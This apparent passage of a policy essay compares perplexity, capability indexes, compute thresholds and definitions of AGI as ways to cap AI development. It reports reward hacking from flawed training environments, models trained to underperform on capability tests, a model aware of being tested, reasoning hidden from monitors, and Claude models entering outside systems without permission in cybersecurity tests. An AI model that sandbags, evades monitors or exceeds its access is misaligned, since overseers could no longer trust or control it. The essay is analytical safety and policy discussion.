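| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

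Anthropic's much lower losses don't show that its models predict text better than OpenAI's. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves. The choice of text alone strongly affects the measurement. *Evaluation*, a chapter of an online tutorial, gives GPT-3's perplexity as 20.5 on one standard collection of text and 1.92 on another. The index scores don't allow a fair comparison between the companies either, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in public ones.

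### What pretraining loss misses

Kaplan's first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable. A limit of 0.89 on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

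Others found the same problem in OpenAI's data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from later training and from models that reason before they answer. In 2026 the mismatch reversed. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had started falling about four to ten times as fast, without a similar acceleration in the capability index.

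In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and estimated how much a cap on loss might slow AI down. Among the reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best ones overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If this also held for the leading companies, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if companies that could no longer improve pretraining put all their effort into other methods.

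Halving the speed could still be worthwhile, since researchers would have about twice as long to improve their monitoring before models reached a given ability. Neither Pachocki nor Altman and Brockman proposed using perplexity alone. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) quotes Pachocki as wanting limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". He acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Kaplan's figures rule out a limit on loss alone, but they don't settle how heavily loss should count among several measures.

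### Making a model look worse

Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but a cap would give them a reason to make their models look less capable. Kaplan's second objection is that they could do this easily. Developers shrink the adjustments they make to a model near the end of pretraining, and changing how they do this can raise the model's loss without weakening the finished product. They could also add other goals to pretraining, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data.

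A company could do all this without deliberately cheating. Each choice might have an innocent explanation, and a company under pressure would find the ones that raise loss more attractive. Customers wouldn't complain, because they don't pay for low pretraining loss. But to look worse on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, which auditors could catch more easily.

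This is a good reason to prefer tests of finished models, but inspection is still needed. OpenAI calculates its published figures on private code, so outsiders cannot check them. A company could also train a model to do badly on a capability test and restore its abilities afterwards. Kaplan wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with much the same access as its staff, so they can test unreleased models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this.

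### Pushing companies toward reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that if companies could not improve pretraining, they might give smaller models much more reinforcement learning, which could make AI less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, each with its own tasks and rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, heavy training can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan says flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

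He also gives results from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training together. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan takes this as preliminary evidence that models with stronger pretraining learn more from alignment training. But Fable 5.2 also seemed aware of being tested more often than the other models, which may partly explain its results. The comparison also doesn't test his main claim, because it varies the size of the model, whereas a cap would lead companies to vary the amount of reinforcement learning. A better test would train copies of the same pretrained model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and audit each one.

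OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as pretraining improves, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning see less of it. Kaplan accepts this, and cites Mythos 5.1's control over its written reasoning as an example. He answers that developers can use the improved models to build stronger monitors. These would help catch actions such as tampering with a test or leaving a restricted environment, but they might share the weaknesses of the models they watch.

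Each company fears the stage of training that the other is more willing to leave alone. A limit on the finished model would cover both stages, but the companies would learn that a model exceeded it only after most of the training was over.

### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. He would combine these with a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

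The simplest alternative would be to limit the computing used in training. Laws in California and New York already use a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to decide which models count as frontier. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than this, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, and many took much less. Kaplan thinks better training methods might let a company stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run above the threshold.

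### Other comparisons with people

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and the capability index compares models with one another. None of the numbers in this dispute compares AI with humans, but researchers have written definitions that use people as the standard.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank AI systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one, at the top level, outperforms everyone. A system can reach a level in one narrow area or across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers call a system that is superhuman across the wide range "artificial superintelligence". They placed ChatGPT at "emerging", the lowest level of general ability. They rightly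 classed the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman at chess, although an amateur could beat it when it started without its queen.

This scale measures ability, because its makers chose to ask whether a system could perform a task, not whether anyone had put it to work. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, and note that people may prefer to give a capable system less autonomy than it could handle. The autonomy scale is closer to a measure of power, because it records how much people let a system do.

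The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This standard, much like Bostrom's, is about ability, but most of the signatories' reasons for the ban concern power. They worry that people would lose control, freedom and their role in the economy. The statement sets one limit for developers, whereas Altman and Brockman, in OpenAI's proposal, imagine a series of limits.

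| Yardstick | How people come into it | Ability or power? |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | They do not, except as authors of the text | Ability at one task |
| Capability index | They do not | Ability at many tasks |
| Top level of *Levels of AGI* | The system outperforms all of them | Ability |
| Statement on Superintelligence | The system significantly outperforms all of them at nearly everything | Ability |
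| Scale of autonomy | They decide how much to let the system do | Power that people grant |
| Tests of evading monitors | They, or their software, try to catch the system | Ability, in a contest close to one for power |

A cap on ability limits power only if power rises with ability. A model's perplexity is the same whether a company runs one copy or ten million, and whether the model answers questions about recipes or runs a power grid. A company could keep every model below the limit and still build a workforce of AI systems larger than any country's. Grace thinks the danger depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own aims. None of the first four measures includes either quantity.

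### Limiting power instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the debate should focus on power instead of intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nobody can define intelligence well enough to rank different species on one scale. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and, like Grace, credit technology rather than better brains for the growth in human power since the Stone Age. AI could increase human power in the same way, provided that people keep control of it.

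In Bales's terms, this is power to do things rather than power over people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want people to control what AI systems can reach and do, whether or not the systems have the right aims. Engineers already have many ways to do this, such as monitoring a system, building in circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong, and giving it access only to what its task requires.

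They also expect ability to matter less than many people fear. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance and missing information leave little room to improve on the best humans at such tasks. If they are right, a model far past OpenAI's limits might still have no great advantage in the contests that matter most for control.

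They also think people will be slow to hand over important decisions to AI. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is safety. An AI tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had done well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

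### The AI Futures Project's reply

Kokotajlo, who argued that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage, now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group responds to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

The group thinks intelligence, like size, is ill-defined but can still be compared in clear cases. It borrows this comparison from a joke paper of 2017, in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues used common arguments against superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. A very long, thin snake is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, and it is hard to say what size a hot air balloon is by weight. Yet everybody knows that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent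 than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about both.

This is a good answer to the claim that comparisons of intelligence are meaningless. It also suggests a problem for OpenAI's limits, which would have to work just above the level of the best people, where comparisons are hardest. But it does not address the point about power. A jumbo jet is much larger than its pilot, yet it goes where the pilot steers it. The group itself is unsure how much the disagreement over definitions matters, since Narayanan and Kapoor eventually accept that dangerously capable AI is worth discussing.

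The group's argument about adoption is more relevant to power. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at hospitals and courts, which are cautious, but the group thinks the least cautious users will determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospitals. Some of those doctors may only have asked for a second opinion, which gives an AI much less power than letting it prescribe. The group's forecasts depend most on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models to build the next ones. The group expects that if these companies developed a superintelligence, they could use it to get around obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading officials to remove regulations.

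In that case the company would gain the power first, and the AI would gain it only if the company lost control of it or came to follow its advice without question. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments should then restrict what companies may let AI do. Governments could enforce those restrictions without measuring intelligence. For example, an inspector can check whether a model has the passwords to a dam's controls much more easily than whether it is twice as intelligent as an engineer.

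But how well limits on access work depends on the model's ability. During Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. A model that can break into a dam's controls does not need to be given access. The inspector's check is therefore most useful for models that are too weak to get around it, and somebody still has to measure models' ability to know which ones those are.
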